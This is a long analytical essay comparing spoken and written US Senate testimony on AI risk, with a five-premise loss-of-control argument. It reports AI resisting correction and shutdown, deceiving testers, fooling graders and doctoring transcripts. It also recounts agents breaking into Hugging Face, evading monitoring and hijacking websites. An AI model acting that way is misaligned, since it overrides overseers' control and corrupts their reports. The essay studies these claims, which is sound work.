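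The other differences are small. In the TIME version, today's choices will have effects "for decades, even centuries", and the senators' cooperation "gives me hope". Marcus's spoken wording was "maybe even centuries" and "some hope".

Brevity weakened Marcus's proposals more than any other part of his speech. He said that independent scientists should be able to examine AI systems before wide release, and that the world may eventually need something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but working on AI safety. Durbin took CERN to be an "international arbiter of nuclear research" and asked which US agency could respond to the challenge. Marcus answered that the country probably needed a cabinet-level organization, and they did not discuss the laboratory further in that exchange.

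In June, with no time limit, Marcus listed eight measures in reply to a single written question. They include audits of systems already in use, public money for AI that can reason about human values, and access for independent scientists. The list has a global agency to coordinate policy in place of the laboratory. It also omits the attack on OpenAI and Microsoft, probably because the senators had asked him what rules he wanted rather than who was to blame.

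### Why witnesses cut things

The time limit is the obvious explanation for the omissions, and counting the words in each missing point is a simple way to test it. Amodei's written sentence about a slowdown has 45 words, which would have taken about 16 seconds to say at his speaking rate, assuming he used his full five minutes. The missing condition on the biology forecast has ten words. He used about 160 words, almost a fifth of the speech, to describe Anthropic, its research and its new model. Such description takes up less than a tenth of the written testimony.

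So Amodei had to cut something for lack of time, but that doesn't explain why he cut the slowdown and kept the product launch. Lack of time better explains why he cut the growth rates. They need a paragraph of explanation and are hard to follow by ear, and he had no obvious reason to hide them.

A witness may also cut from the spoken statement whatever the committee can't act on. Blumenthal said in July that he wanted to move from general principles to "real laws, enforceable laws", and Amodei used about 30% of his speech for recommendations. Amodei's written remark that long-term risks are hard to approach through policy is direct evidence for this explanation, because he volunteered it before the hearing.

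Witnesses narrow their subject even when they have unlimited space. *Written Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (2023), filed for a hearing on AI and human rights that June, mentions existential risk in its opening paragraph. Mądry, a computer scientist at MIT, then sets it aside to focus on one issue he considers urgent, the damage AI could do to the foundations of society.

Usefulness to the committee doesn't explain everything Amodei did, though. The senators were readiest to act on elections. Blumenthal's first question was about them, and election security also comes first in his office's account of the hearing, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders About Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. But Amodei gave misinformation only one word in his speech. A committee drafting a testing law would also want to know its likely cost.

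Some witnesses may worry about sounding like science fiction. Amodei used that phrase about long-term risks, so he had thought about it, and he avoided the word "existential". But Blumenthal had already spoken of "human extinction" and an "existential threat" before any witness began, which left little embarrassment to avoid, though Amodei may have settled on his wording before he knew that. He talked readily about autonomous AI once the discussion was under way, so this explanation fits his choice of words better than his choice of subjects.

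If company interest explained Amodei's cuts, they should mostly favour Anthropic, but they are mixed. He dropped the warning about a slowdown and the demand that developers "should have to comply" with strict security standards, both of which could be expensive for Anthropic. But he also dropped the argument most flattering to the company, that being at the frontier lets it develop safety techniques and warn others. He also strengthened the call for tests before release, which would bind Anthropic.

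Later events give some help in interpreting the 2023 testimony. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman, back before the Senate in May 2025, stressed that ill-considered regulation must not leave American AI efforts "slowed down". This fits his company's interest, but the hearing was about beating China, and witnesses with other motives might have said the same. Anthropic, by contrast, proposed in June 2026 that developers should be required to test their models and have an independent evaluator review the results, with fines tied to global revenue (Quartz, 2026). Amodei again compared AI to cars and aircraft. The proposal makes it unlikely that his support for testing in 2023 was just for show, though a large company can also benefit from rules that its smaller rivals struggle to afford. The proposal doesn't explain the silence about a slowdown.

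Amodei's own written reason is the best explanation available for the cut to long-term risks, and the time limit is the best explanation for the cut to growth rates. Only for the slowdown does company interest remain a serious possible explanation, along with ordinary tact. Blumenthal had just said that any new rules must avoid stifling innovation, and a witness asking him for strict rules had little to gain from saying that they might stifle it.

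Better evidence could show why Amodei left the slowdown sentence out of his speech. A dated draft with the sentence crossed out would show that he considered saying it, and a note in the margin might explain why he cut it. A long interview from the same month would show whether he mentioned the slowdown when he had more time. A direct question would have been the simplest test, but no senator asked whether his testing rules would slow the industry down. Witnesses with no company to protect are also a useful comparison. Russell, a professor, spent part of his five minutes that day denying any real trade-off between safety and innovation, so the time limit did not keep every witness from raising the subject.

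### The senators also had the written version

The differences between the spoken and written versions could mean very little. Senators receive the written testimony and the public can download it, so a witness who shortens it aloud has withheld nothing.

The argument is especially strong for the July hearing. Blumenthal told the panel that people's nightmares about AI were reinforced "by the testimony that I've read from each of you", and the Senate Judiciary Committee's record supports his claim to have read it. He retold an anecdote that Russell had included only in writing. He also asked Amodei about the biosecurity experts described in the written testimony, and mentioned a conversation they had had on the subject. Hawley cited the first policy recommendation in Amodei's written testimony and asked about chips based on it. Amodei had also offered a more detailed private briefing to any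 senator who wanted one.

That covers two of the five senators present. Klobuchar and Blackburn asked about scams, privacy and musicians' rights without referring to anything Amodei had written, and Ossoff doesn't speak in the record. The transcript doesn't show whether these three or their staff read the written testimony. Most people who watched the video probably never opened it. Durbin's use of Marcus's line about democracy suggests that senators, too, tend to repeat what they have just heard.

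People who read the written testimony can also miss a distinction. Later in the July hearing Blumenthal, who had read the testimony and heard the speech, said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away". Amodei's forecast of two to three years, both in writing and aloud, was about the misuse of biology, and he had to separate the two forecasts again in his reply.

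Amodei warned the Senate in writing of a possible slowdown and did not repeat the warning at the hearing. It would be wrong to report that he concealed it, since the Senate Judiciary Committee published his written testimony.

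## Finding what was cut from the loss-of-control argument: Russell, Bengio and later witnesses

Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that autonomous AI might threaten humanity, but he chose to talk about biology instead. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, the two professors testifying beside him, made that threat their main subject. Their testimony needs a slightly different method because loss of control is the conclusion of an argument with several steps. A witness can state the conclusion and most of the steps but omit the one that would convince a listener. It therefore helps to list the steps before checking the testimony for each one.

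### The argument in five premises

No witness set out the argument in exactly this form, but most of what they said about loss of control fits one of five premises:

1. AI may come to exceed human ability at most or all of the tasks that matter.
2. Its goals may differ from ours, because nobody knows how to give a system exactly the goals people intend.
3. Such a system would resist correction. It doesn't have to fear death or hate people. If someone switches it off or changes its goals, it can't achieve the goals it has now, so almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent this.
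4. People may not notice the problem, or may be unable to stop the system once they do.
5. Little time is left to solve this.

The first four premises make the case that there is a danger, and the fifth adds that it is urgent. Someone who expects superhuman AI in a century can accept the first four and still see no need for a law this year.

Each premise can also be wrong. Progress might stall, or training might produce goals close enough to the intended ones. The third premise assumes a system that pursues a goal over time and can foresee being switched off, which may not be true of a program that only answers the question it is given. If the first three premises hold but people can still notice and stop the system, the result is a damaging incident rather than a catastrophe.

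The third premise separates this argument from ordinary worries about faulty products. Without it, a system with the wrong goal is like any other software with a bug, which engineers find and fix.

### What each witness said

*Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023) and *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) support all five premises in writing. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) supports three. The grid compares these texts with the same witnesses' speeches and adds only the speeches of four other witnesses. Those four also filed written testimony, so for them "left out" means left out of the speech.

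"Supported" means the witness backed the premise with a reason, an example or someone else's expert opinion. "Stated" means the witness asserted the premise without backing it. "Analogy" means the witness offered a comparison instead of the premise.

| Witness | Text | 1. Greater ability | 2. Different goals | 3. Resists correction | 4. Hard to notice or stop | 5. Little time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
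| Russell, 2023 | Speech | Supported | Supported | Analogy | Supported | Stated |
| Russell, 2023 | Written | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Bengio, 2023 | Speech | Supported | Stated | Left out | Stated | Supported |
| Bengio, 2023 | Written | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Toner, 2024 | Speech | Supported | Left out | Left out | Stated | Supported |
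| Toner, 2024 | Written | Supported | Stated | Left out | Supported | Supported |
| Saunders, 2024 | Speech | Supported | Supported | Stated | Supported | Supported |
| Mitchell, 2024 | Speech | Left out | Left out | Left out | Stated | Left out |
| Harris, 2024 | Speech | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | Speech | Supported | Supported | Supported in part | Supported | Supported |

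Some of these marks are judgement calls. Mitchell gets one "stated" for saying that the industry was building systems it didn't fully understand, although she was talking about existing systems. "Supported" also covers a wide range, from a worked-out mechanism to a report that many researchers agree.

### Russell and power "forever"

Russell has worked for a decade on what he calls the problem of control. In writing, he asked how people could "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us". He asked almost the same question aloud, without the word "eventually".

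"Forever" makes the problem much harder because it rules out methods that usually work. A safeguard with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 37% chance of lasting a century. Russell didn't explain this in his speech, but he came close to explaining it during questions, when he praised nuclear regulation. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he recalls that the standard for reactor designs used to be one major core accident every 10,000 years and is now one every 10 million.

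He supported the second premise well, even in five minutes. He called it the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and got his wish. His example was social media algorithms that companies trained to maximize clicks and that learned to manipulate users. He added that nobody knows what objectives large language models have, because they learn to imitate people and probably absorb human goals in the process.

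The written version explains how that could happen. People choose their words to persuade, to sell or to win a spouse, so a model that learns to imitate the words may also learn to pursue those aims, and something in a conversation can then activate one of them. Russell's example was an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told the journalist Kevin Roose, for pages, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Russell left this out of his speech.

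The speech is weakest on the third premise. Russell cited Alan Turing's 1951 warning that people should expect machines to take control. He said that ignoring it was like replying to an email from approaching aliens with "Humanity is currently out of the office." Aliens can be expected to have plans of their own, but the comparison doesn't explain why a machine that people built would. Russell gave the reason in writing, in a 30-word sentence that is shorter than the 40-word alien comparison. He wrote that a more intelligent system can pre-empt human interference, acquire resources and deceive people to achieve whatever objective it has.

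Russell's spoken versions of the Turing quotation and the joke about aliens were more alarming than the written ones. Turing wrote that it "seems probable" that machines would soon outstrip us, and Russell dropped the "probable". In the written joke the aliens give 50 years' notice, but in the speech their arrival is "impending".

Leaving out the third premise also affected how Russell's proposals sounded. He asked for a kill switch that must be activated if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself. Blumenthal later returned to the idea, using Microsoft's term "safety brakes", and Amodei agreed that it made sense. Nobody pointed out that a system like the one in Russell's written testimony would have a reason to disable the switch.

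Russell also told the senators that he had estimated the cash value of general-purpose AI at "at least" $14 quadrillion. In his written testimony the figure is "about" $14 quadrillion, and he explains where it comes from only there. He supposes that AI could give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, which would take roughly ten times the world's present output, and he converts the gain into a present value. He doesn't give the discount rate, but it can be estimated. World output was about $100 trillion a year, so the gain would be about $900 trillion a year. If that gain lasted forever, it would be worth $14 quadrillion at a discount rate of a little over 6% and $30 quadrillion at 3%, so his figure is a rough indication of size.

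Russell used the $14 quadrillion figure to explain why the work won't stop, calling it a "huge magnet" that pulls the field forward, though a listener could easily take it for a sales pitch. It supports the first and fifth premises, but the figure depends on people being able to control the technology well enough to collect the money.

Russell cut from his speech both the forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive and his doubts about them. In his written testimony, he cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 5 to 20 years and said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wouldn't be surprised by something like human-level AI within a decade. But Russell thought that more data and computing power were unlikely to be enough. He listed three missing breakthroughs, including a way for AI to plan over long periods, and said it was very difficult to predict when anyone would find them.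 In the speech, he reduced this to saying that many researchers see human-level AI "on the horizon" and that language models are one piece of the puzzle.

In his speech, Russell also left out a good argument for preparing anyway. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine", and the next morning Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. But Blumenthal read out the Rutherford quotation as soon as the speeches were over.

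*AI Regulation*, the text of Russell's speech that his research centre posted, is slightly blunter than what he said. In the posted text, language models "do not constitute AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and there is "no tradeoff" between safety and innovation. The printed record has "In my view" before the first claim and "no real tradeoff" in the second. The record and the video are therefore better evidence of how confident he was.

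### Bengio's missing off switch

Bengio's speech is about 620 words, some 220 fewer than Amodei's, and about 60% of it covers what governments should do. He named four factors they can influence: who has access to powerful AI, whether it acts as intended, how capable it is, and how much it can affect the world. These are useful headings for a law, but they don't explain how anyone would lose control. Bengio mentioned "loss of control of superhuman AIs" and "rogue AIs" without saying how either would come about.

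Bengio's written explanation is the clearest in any of these texts. For the second premise, he compared giving an AI a goal to writing a contract. No contract can list every circumstance, so the other party can follow its wording and still defeat its purpose. He added that any lawmaker has seen people do this with laws. The comparison was well suited to a Senate committee, but he left it out of his speech and said only that an AI system might develop strategies "misaligned with our values and norms".

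The third premise follows from the second. An AI may conclude that it can't achieve its goal if someone turns it off, and if someone then tries, "a conflict may ensue". The designer may have intended the system to protect itself, but self-protection can also arise as a means to some other goal. Bengio mentioned the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer turns on its crew, and wrote that the idea may sound like science fiction "but it is sound and real computer science".

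Bengio supported the fourth premise with a series of questions. If a superhuman AI had internet access and a bank account, would it be impossible for it to copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud, or pay people to work for it? He argued that safety requires strong guarantees that these things can't happen, and that nobody has them. This is weaker than his case for the third premise, because a critic can agree that none of it is impossible and still think it very unlikely, and the questions don't help to estimate how likely it is.

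The two sentences about turning the system off total 33 words. The time limit is a poor explanation for the omission because Bengio used fewer words than Amodei, unless he spoke much more slowly, which the video would show. He may have worried about sounding like science fiction, though he did say "rogue AIs" to the senators. Most likely, he thought a committee drafting a law needed recommendations more than an explanation of the mechanism.

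Before any witness spoke, Blumenthal raised the missing premise by warning of a device "in effect, programmed to resist any turning off". This is the less worrying half of Bengio's explanation, because a rule against programming AI to resist shutdown would deal with it. Bengio's larger point was that an AI could resist shutdown without anyone programming it to. No witness made this distinction at the hearing.

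Bengio was also less precise about time when he spoke. His written estimate for human-level AI is "a few years to a couple of decades", but in the speech he said "a few years or decades", which has no clear upper limit.

### Insiders in September 2024

In September 2024 the same subcommittee heard from four people who had worked in AI companies or helped to govern them. Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, testified mainly about what people in the industry believe. In Hendrix's transcript, she tells the senators that many insiders expect AI as smart as people in 10 or 20 years, and some in one to three. She adds that many of these people think it could, at the extreme, cause "literal human extinction", but she doesn't explain how.

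Toner came closer to an explanation in writing. She reported that many company heads and experts think it possible, or even likely, that people could not control AI smarter than themselves. She called current safety methods "bandaids" that probably won't hold as systems get smarter. A footnote quotes Amodei, who put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and Altman, who said the bad case was "lights out for all of us". Neither man had said anything so stark in his own 2023 Senate testimony.

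Toner was well placed to know what insiders thought, and her claim that they take the danger seriously is hard to dismiss. But insiders can be wrong, and her speech gave senators no way to judge whether they were.

Toner's written testimony also describes a version of the danger that doesn't need the third premise, because no machine has to resist anything. People might gradually hand more control to machines "until the morning when we wake up" and find that they have none left. Someone who doubts that a computer would defy people may find this much easier to accept, but Toner cut it from her speech and kept the warning about extinction.

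William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, gave the fullest version of the argument that the Senate heard aloud that day. To support the first premise, he said that he had trained for years for an international computer science competition, and that OpenAI's newest system had just gone from failing to qualify to winning a gold medal. He thought AI that could do most jobs might be only three years away.

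For the second premise, Saunders explained that companies train AI systems by having human supervisors reward them when they *appear* to be doing the right thing. He warned that future systems might find new ways to manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehaviour until after release. He didn't say why they would, but listeners could work out part of the reason, because training that rewards appearances also rewards hiding mistakes. As evidence for the fourth premise, he said that OpenAI had given the problem to his team, that the team had to work things out as it went along, and that it no longer existed.

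Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris, on the same panel, used almost none of the five premises. They were making a different argument, so it would be wrong to treat the missing premises as cuts.

Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta. He said that Facebook decided in 2018 to show people fewer viral videos, but users left for TikTok, and Facebook and Instagram ended up promoting much the same kind of video to win them back. He concluded that voluntary restraint fails because a less careful competitor takes advantage of it, so laws must say "shall" and not "may". Mitchell, a former Google researcher, described an industry that rewarded launches and overlooked harms it could have foreseen. In response, she and her colleagues had tried to make caution something a company could launch. They introduced model cards, documents that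 state what a model is for and how well it works for groups it might treat unfairly.

In its strongest form, their case is that lawmakers don't have to settle any of the five premises. AI already does harm that anyone can check, and the cause is equally visible, since companies gain by moving fast while other people suffer the consequences. The same incentive would make a future disaster more likely. Congress is unlikely to restrain companies over predicted harms if it can't do so over present ones. Any stricter rules later would also build on liability, documentation and research done before development begins.

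Saunders's point about hiding is a problem for this, because documents and tests protect people only if a system behaves after release as it did before. So the two sides disagree mostly about whether future systems will remain testable. None of the four opening statements included a case of an AI deceiving its testers.

The witnesses disagreed much less about what to do. Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all asked for better protection for whistleblowers, and Toner wrote that her proposals would help with present harms as well as future ones. Saunders told the senators that the witnesses could find common ground despite their different concerns. Their shared proposals didn't depend on the disputed premises, which gave them all another reason to skip those premises.

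### Kokotajlo and a real incident

Mitchell worked for Hugging Face when she testified. Two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Daniel Kokotajlo could tell the Senate about an actual case of AI acting against its operators' intentions.

Kokotajlo's version of the first premise concerns how AI is made. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to reach superintelligence by automating AI research, and that AI already writes almost all of their code. He put the chance that they will automate the whole research process by the end of 2028 at about 50%, which he called a personal guess. This figure is easy to misquote because it is a forecast of automated research, not superintelligence or a disaster.

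Automated research also supports his fourth premise. A group of about a thousand agents attacked Hugging Face, and he expects companies with automated research to run groups hundreds of times larger. He said that people now manage AI workers but would become more like the board of directors of a company staffed only by AI, relying on the AI's own explanations of what was happening. He quoted Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who says he barely looks at raw code any more.

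Kokotajlo then gave three reasons why misalignment, where an AI's goals differ from the intended ones, will become harder to notice. AI systems are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test will soon reveal almost nothing about behaviour elsewhere. Developers have been able to follow a model's thinking by reading its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering, but he said this "golden era" seemed to be ending. AI is also becoming better than people at hacking, and he feared that a misaligned system could erase evidence of its actions. He said there were already cases of AI trying to fool grading systems and doctor transcripts of its activity.

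Each reason undermines a different safeguard. If tests stop working, developers can still read the model's reasoning, and if the reasoning becomes uninformative, they can still check the records. Kokotajlo claims that all three are getting worse together, which is more serious than any one of them getting worse alone. Blumenthal (2026) made a related point in a letter to Altman three weeks earlier, citing reports that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to audit and more prone to deception. The two men may have relied on the same reports, so the letter doesn't independently confirm Kokotajlo's claim.

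The Hugging Face break-in supports some premises better than others. It is good evidence for the second because, according to Kokotajlo, the agents knew their actions were outside the task and carried on. It also supports the first half of the fourth, because the agents had apparently done reasonably well in alignment tests, so the tests gave little warning. OpenAI doesn't deny the basic facts. A legal group sued it over the break-in the day before the hearing, and Liu reports that the company called the suit meritless but accepted that the incident was serious.

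The evidence for the third premise is mixed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for not taking more drastic action once its researchers knew that the agents had gone rogue. If he was right, the incident continued partly because people decided not to stop it, which is not evidence of whether the agents would have resisted. Blumenthal, however, alleges in his letter that the agents ran a sprawling campaign to evade OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring, and hijacked public websites to coordinate. Evading monitoring is close to resisting correction. But both letters are accusations by senators demanding answers, not the findings of an investigation.

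Kokotajlo complained that a proper investigation had been impossible. He said there had been several rogue groups, and OpenAI let the evaluator METR examine only one incident, with six days on the premises. He compared this to being invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one worker's death but forbidden to ask about the other dinosaurs that had escaped.

### Incidents and the third premise

The witnesses left out the third premise most often. Mitchell and Harris did not need it, but none of the five witnesses who warned of losing control explained aloud why a capable system would resist correction. On this point, Saunders and Kokotajlo said only that AI might hide what it was doing, which is one way of resisting. Russell and Bengio had each written the reason down in about 30 words.

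Senators could find the full argument elsewhere, in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). The statement, of up to five pages, argues that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies this risk. He submitted the statement to one of Schumer's closed forums, so anyone who knows the debate only from filmed hearings will have missed it.

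The omission makes loss of control sound like a problem that existing law can handle. At the 2026 hearing, Hawley proposed the rule "if you break it, you pay for it". That rule suits a break-in at one company but would do little about a system that nobody could switch off. The opening statements had given senators no reason to expect such a system.

Incidents have replaced analogies as support for the second premise and for the part of the fourth about noticing. Kokotajlo cited a thousand agents and a named victim, while Russell used King Midas. The change is smaller than it looks, because Russell also gave the social media example in his speech and the Bing chatbot in his written testimony. Kokotajlo still used analogies, but mostly for institutions, such as the board of directors and the badly run dinosaur park.

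Lawmakers also cite the incident, but not always to make the same argument. About a week after OpenAI disclosed it, Senator Maria Cantwell told a hearing that a model had broken out of its "sandbox", or sealed test environment, to attack Hugging Face. In the Senate Commerce Committee's account, her next sentence is about AI designing viruses and toxins, which is mainly a misuse risk. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) describes separate demands for information from lawmakers worried about AI escaping human control.

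Hawley's letter to Altman still cited expert opinion alongside the break-in, quoting a statement by three Anthropic researchers that AI has a greater than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade. An incident that people survived can't establish a figure like that, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction still has to rely on reasoning or expert judgement.

An incident could also illustrate the third premise, most clearly if a group of agents received an order to stop and worked to keep going. Axios reports Hawley as saying that OpenAI redacted many important details from its report on Hugging Face, so the public can't rule out that such an incident has already happened.

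## Reading answers given under questioning

Lawmakers could have asked the Senate witnesses why an AI system would resist correction, which their speeches did not explain. During questioning, lawmakers choose the subject. A witness can leave a topic out of a prepared text without anyone noticing, but if the witness avoids it after a senator raises it, the transcript will show that.

A good follow-up question can draw out within seconds what the first answer left out. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of May 2023, Graham asks Altman whether AI could let a drone select a target itself. Altman replies that "we shouldn't allow that", which answers a different question. When Graham asks again whether it can be done, Altman says "Sure."

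The same exchange shows why answers can be poor evidence. Graham had begun by asking how AI could change warfare and given Altman one minute to reply. Altman had protested that the subject was very far from his expertise. His "Sure" is good evidence that he thought such a drone was possible, but almost no evidence about drones themselves.

Witnesses also improvise their wording, and lawmakers then restate it. When Graham asked Montgomery whether she agreed that AI needed a new agency, she said she "would have some nuances" and wanted to build on what already existed. After a few interruptions, Graham summarized this as "IBM says we don't need an agency," which is close to her view but is his wording. Asked whether AI tools should need a licence, she had said only "some of them, potentially, yes" when he interrupted again.

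Politeness also makes answers harder to interpret. Blumenthal asked Altman whether independent laboratories should test AI models and publish something like nutrition labels. Altman called it a great idea, then talked about companies publishing their own test results before adding that independent audits were very important. A witness loses little by praising a senator's idea, so the details that follow are better evidence than the praise. Large companies also rehearse their witnesses, so an answer that sounds spontaneous may have been prepared.

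### Three things to write down

Notes on each exchange should include the lawmaker's question word for word, the question the witness actually answered, and any part of the lawmaker's question left unanswered. The exact wording matters because lawmakers often ask two questions at once or suggest an answer within the question. The notes should also mark anything the lawmaker supplied, since a witness who goes along with it may not have endorsed it.

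The easiest way to identify the question a witness actually answered is to read the answer alone and work out what question it would fully answer. If that leaves part of the legislator's question unanswered, readers need to check the rest of the hearing and any written answers before treating the gap as evasion, because the witness may have come back to the point or never had the chance.

### The "worst fear" exchange

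Blumenthal's first round of questions on 16 May 2023 is the best-known example. The table follows it turn by turn.

| Speaker | What the speaker asks or answers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal | Quotes Altman as having called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Suggests Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", which is Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Asks what Altman's is, and whether he shares the concern | Both questions |
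| Altman | Expects a large effect on jobs that is hard to predict, with better jobs in the end. Calls GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature" | His nightmare, and what he meant by the quoted line |
| Montgomery | Takes up "the jobs point" and describes IBM's training programmes | The same |
| Marcus | Discusses labels and jobs, then says he doubts that Altman's worst fear is employment and that Altman "never told us" what it is | The same, but now everyone knows it |
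| Blumenthal | Asks Altman "if he cares to respond" | The same |
| Altman | Returns to jobs, then says his worst fear is that the industry will "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways | Which harm, how it would come about, how likely it is, and what the quoted line meant |
| Blumenthal | Thanks him and hands over to Hawley | The same |

The quoted line comes from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a February 2015 post on Altman's personal blog that predates OpenAI. Blumenthal quoted it accurately, but the rest of the post rules out his interpretation. Altman compared superhuman AI with other threats, such as an engineered virus, which he thought more likely but unlikely to kill everyone. He also explained how AI could kill everyone without malice. Most goals could make use of resources that people now use, so a machine largely indifferent to people might wipe them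 out while pursuing one. Altman had therefore published a version of the loss-of-control argument eight years before the hearing.

On the charitable reading, Altman followed the chairman. Blumenthal had offered an interpretation about jobs, said it was his own nightmare too, and asked whether Altman shared it. A witness who wants to stay on good terms with a committee will tend to answer the part about jobs. When Marcus objected, Altman widened his answer to the whole world and added, "It's why we started the company." OpenAI was not founded out of fear of unemployment, so a listener who knew its history could work out what he was alluding to. Two weeks later, he signed a public statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so he was evidently not hiding the belief from the public.

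The critical reading starts from the fact that Altman knew what he had meant in 2015, yet twice let a mistaken account of his words stand in the official record. He had time to correct the senator, since a correction would have taken ten words and his answer about jobs runs to about 330. His second answer came after a direct challenge, yet its phrase "significant harm to the world" could describe anything from rigged elections to extinction. When Hawley asked a few minutes later whether AI might manipulate voters, a danger senators already had in mind, Altman was specific. He called it "one of my areas of greatest concern" and described how a model would persuade people one at a time.

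The charitable reading is good enough for Altman's first answer, but the second is harder to excuse, because he still spent about a third of it on jobs after Marcus had removed that suggestion. He signed the statement on extinction two weeks later, so he is unlikely to have changed his mind and was probably choosing what to say to this audience. His motive could have been commercial, or he could have feared that talk of extinction would derail a discussion about licensing.

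Altman said nothing false in either answer. A writer can accurately report that Blumenthal read Altman's own statement about humanity's existence to him, and that Altman neither explained nor repeated it in his two answers. It would be wrong to write that Altman told the Senate his worst fear was unemployment, or that he denied a risk of extinction.

Blumenthal shares the responsibility. He could have asked "What kind of harm?" but he thanked Altman for setting an example to the industry.

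### Pauses and tone of voice

In his key sentence, Altman begins with "we cause significant", breaks off, and begins again with "we, the field, the technology, the industry". He may have been looking for a milder noun than the one he had in mind, or he may have noticed that "we" sounded like OpenAI alone and wanted to spread the blame. The video shows how long he paused, but a pause of any length fits both explanations.

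People are bad at judging whether a speaker is lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled the results of about 200 studies of such judgments in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006). Participants were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would have scored 50%. Viewers who already distrust a witness will probably also read more into a pause than other viewers.

When a speaker's printed words have two possible meanings, tone can help show which one was intended. Altman told Hawley that OpenAI would love it if people used its products less, "because we don't have enough GPUs", the chips that run its models. In the transcript, this could be a serious claim about the company's incentives or a joke about a shortage. A laugh in the recording would suggest a joke, but the claim could still be true.

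### Kennedy's request for reforms

Kennedy's question made vague answers difficult. He told the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress didn't understand AI, that Congress might regulate it badly anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it, on purpose or by accident, to kill everyone. He asked each of them to name, in plain English, two or three reforms they would make if they were "king or queen for a day".

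Montgomery, who went first, began with transparency and governance. Kennedy asked what she meant by transparency, who would do the governing, and which rules she had in mind. After these questions, she said that the law should identify the most dangerous uses of AI. Kennedy warned Marcus to give him specifics instead of concepts, and both Marcus and Altman replied with numbered lists.

| Witness | Reforms | In the opening statement? |
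|---|---|---|
| Montgomery | Rules for the highest-risk uses; impact assessments; disclosure of training data and of how a model performs | Mostly, but not the disclosure of training data |
| Marcus | A safety review before wide release, as for new drugs; an agency to monitor released systems and recall them; money for research on trustworthy AI | The review, yes; the agency, no; the research only as an international laboratory |
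| Altman | An agency that grants and withdraws licences; tests for dangerous capabilities; independent audits | Licensing and testing, yes; the agency, no; audits only as something OpenAI already did |

Altman's second reform is the most relevant to the "worst fear" exchange. He gave the example of a dangerous model that can copy itself and escape into the outside world. This was the closest he came that day to describing loss of control, and he said explicitly that he was responding to Kennedy's third assumption. Once Kennedy had raised the death of everyone as a practical problem, Altman was willing to discuss how to test for one way it could happen. That supports the charitable reading a little, although he still didn't say how likely he thought it was.

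None of the three witnesses endorsed the claim that a "berserk wing" exists. Kennedy had asked them to assume it, so their silence about whether it was true isn't agreement. A clip that left out the word "assume" and showed only their answers would make them look far more alarmed than they were.

Kennedy got concrete proposals, but a list of three reforms doesn't cover what each would cost or who would oppose it. He also asked Altman about his pay, and Altman answered under oath that he had no equity in OpenAI.

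### A point about open models in July 2023

At the July hearing, Amodei made a claim in answer to Blumenthal that he had left out of his opening statement. Blumenthal had asked about open-source AI, meaning models that developers publish for anyone to download and run. He and Hawley had already written to Meta to complain about its release of one such model, LLaMA.

Amodei said that open source was good in most fields of science and that he had no great objection to smaller open models, but he worried about where larger ones were heading. Once a company publishes a model, it can no longer watch how people use it, cut off someone who misuses it, or change what the model will do, as it can when the model stays on its own servers.

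This fills a gap in Amodei's written forecast about biology, which depended on whether "appropriate guardrails" were in place. Once a developer has published a model, it can't add guardrails to other people's copies.

The question was leading, and Anthropic sells access to models on its own servers, so open models compete with it. That commercial interest is a reason to doubt Amodei's forecast that larger open models would become dangerous, which depended on his own judgement. It matters less for his central claim, which doesn't depend on his honesty because anyone who knows how software works can check it. Bengio, who had no such product to sell, gave a similar answer. He had supported open source throughout his career but thought governments should define which systems were too dangerous to publish.

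### The New York City Council asks for a number

Altman's questioners in 2023 never asked him how likely his worst fear was. On 5 October 2026, the New York City Council asked four companies that kind of question. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that it was the first hearing of all 51 members since 2022, and that the council was considering ten AI bills. The companies' representatives testified under oath, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Chen (2026) lists the people the companies planned to send in *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*: Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Logan Graham of Anthropic, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta.

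Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each of them to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". This could mean the chance that the worst case happens or the number of people it would kill. The question also specifies no time period, which matters a lot because risk accumulates over the years.

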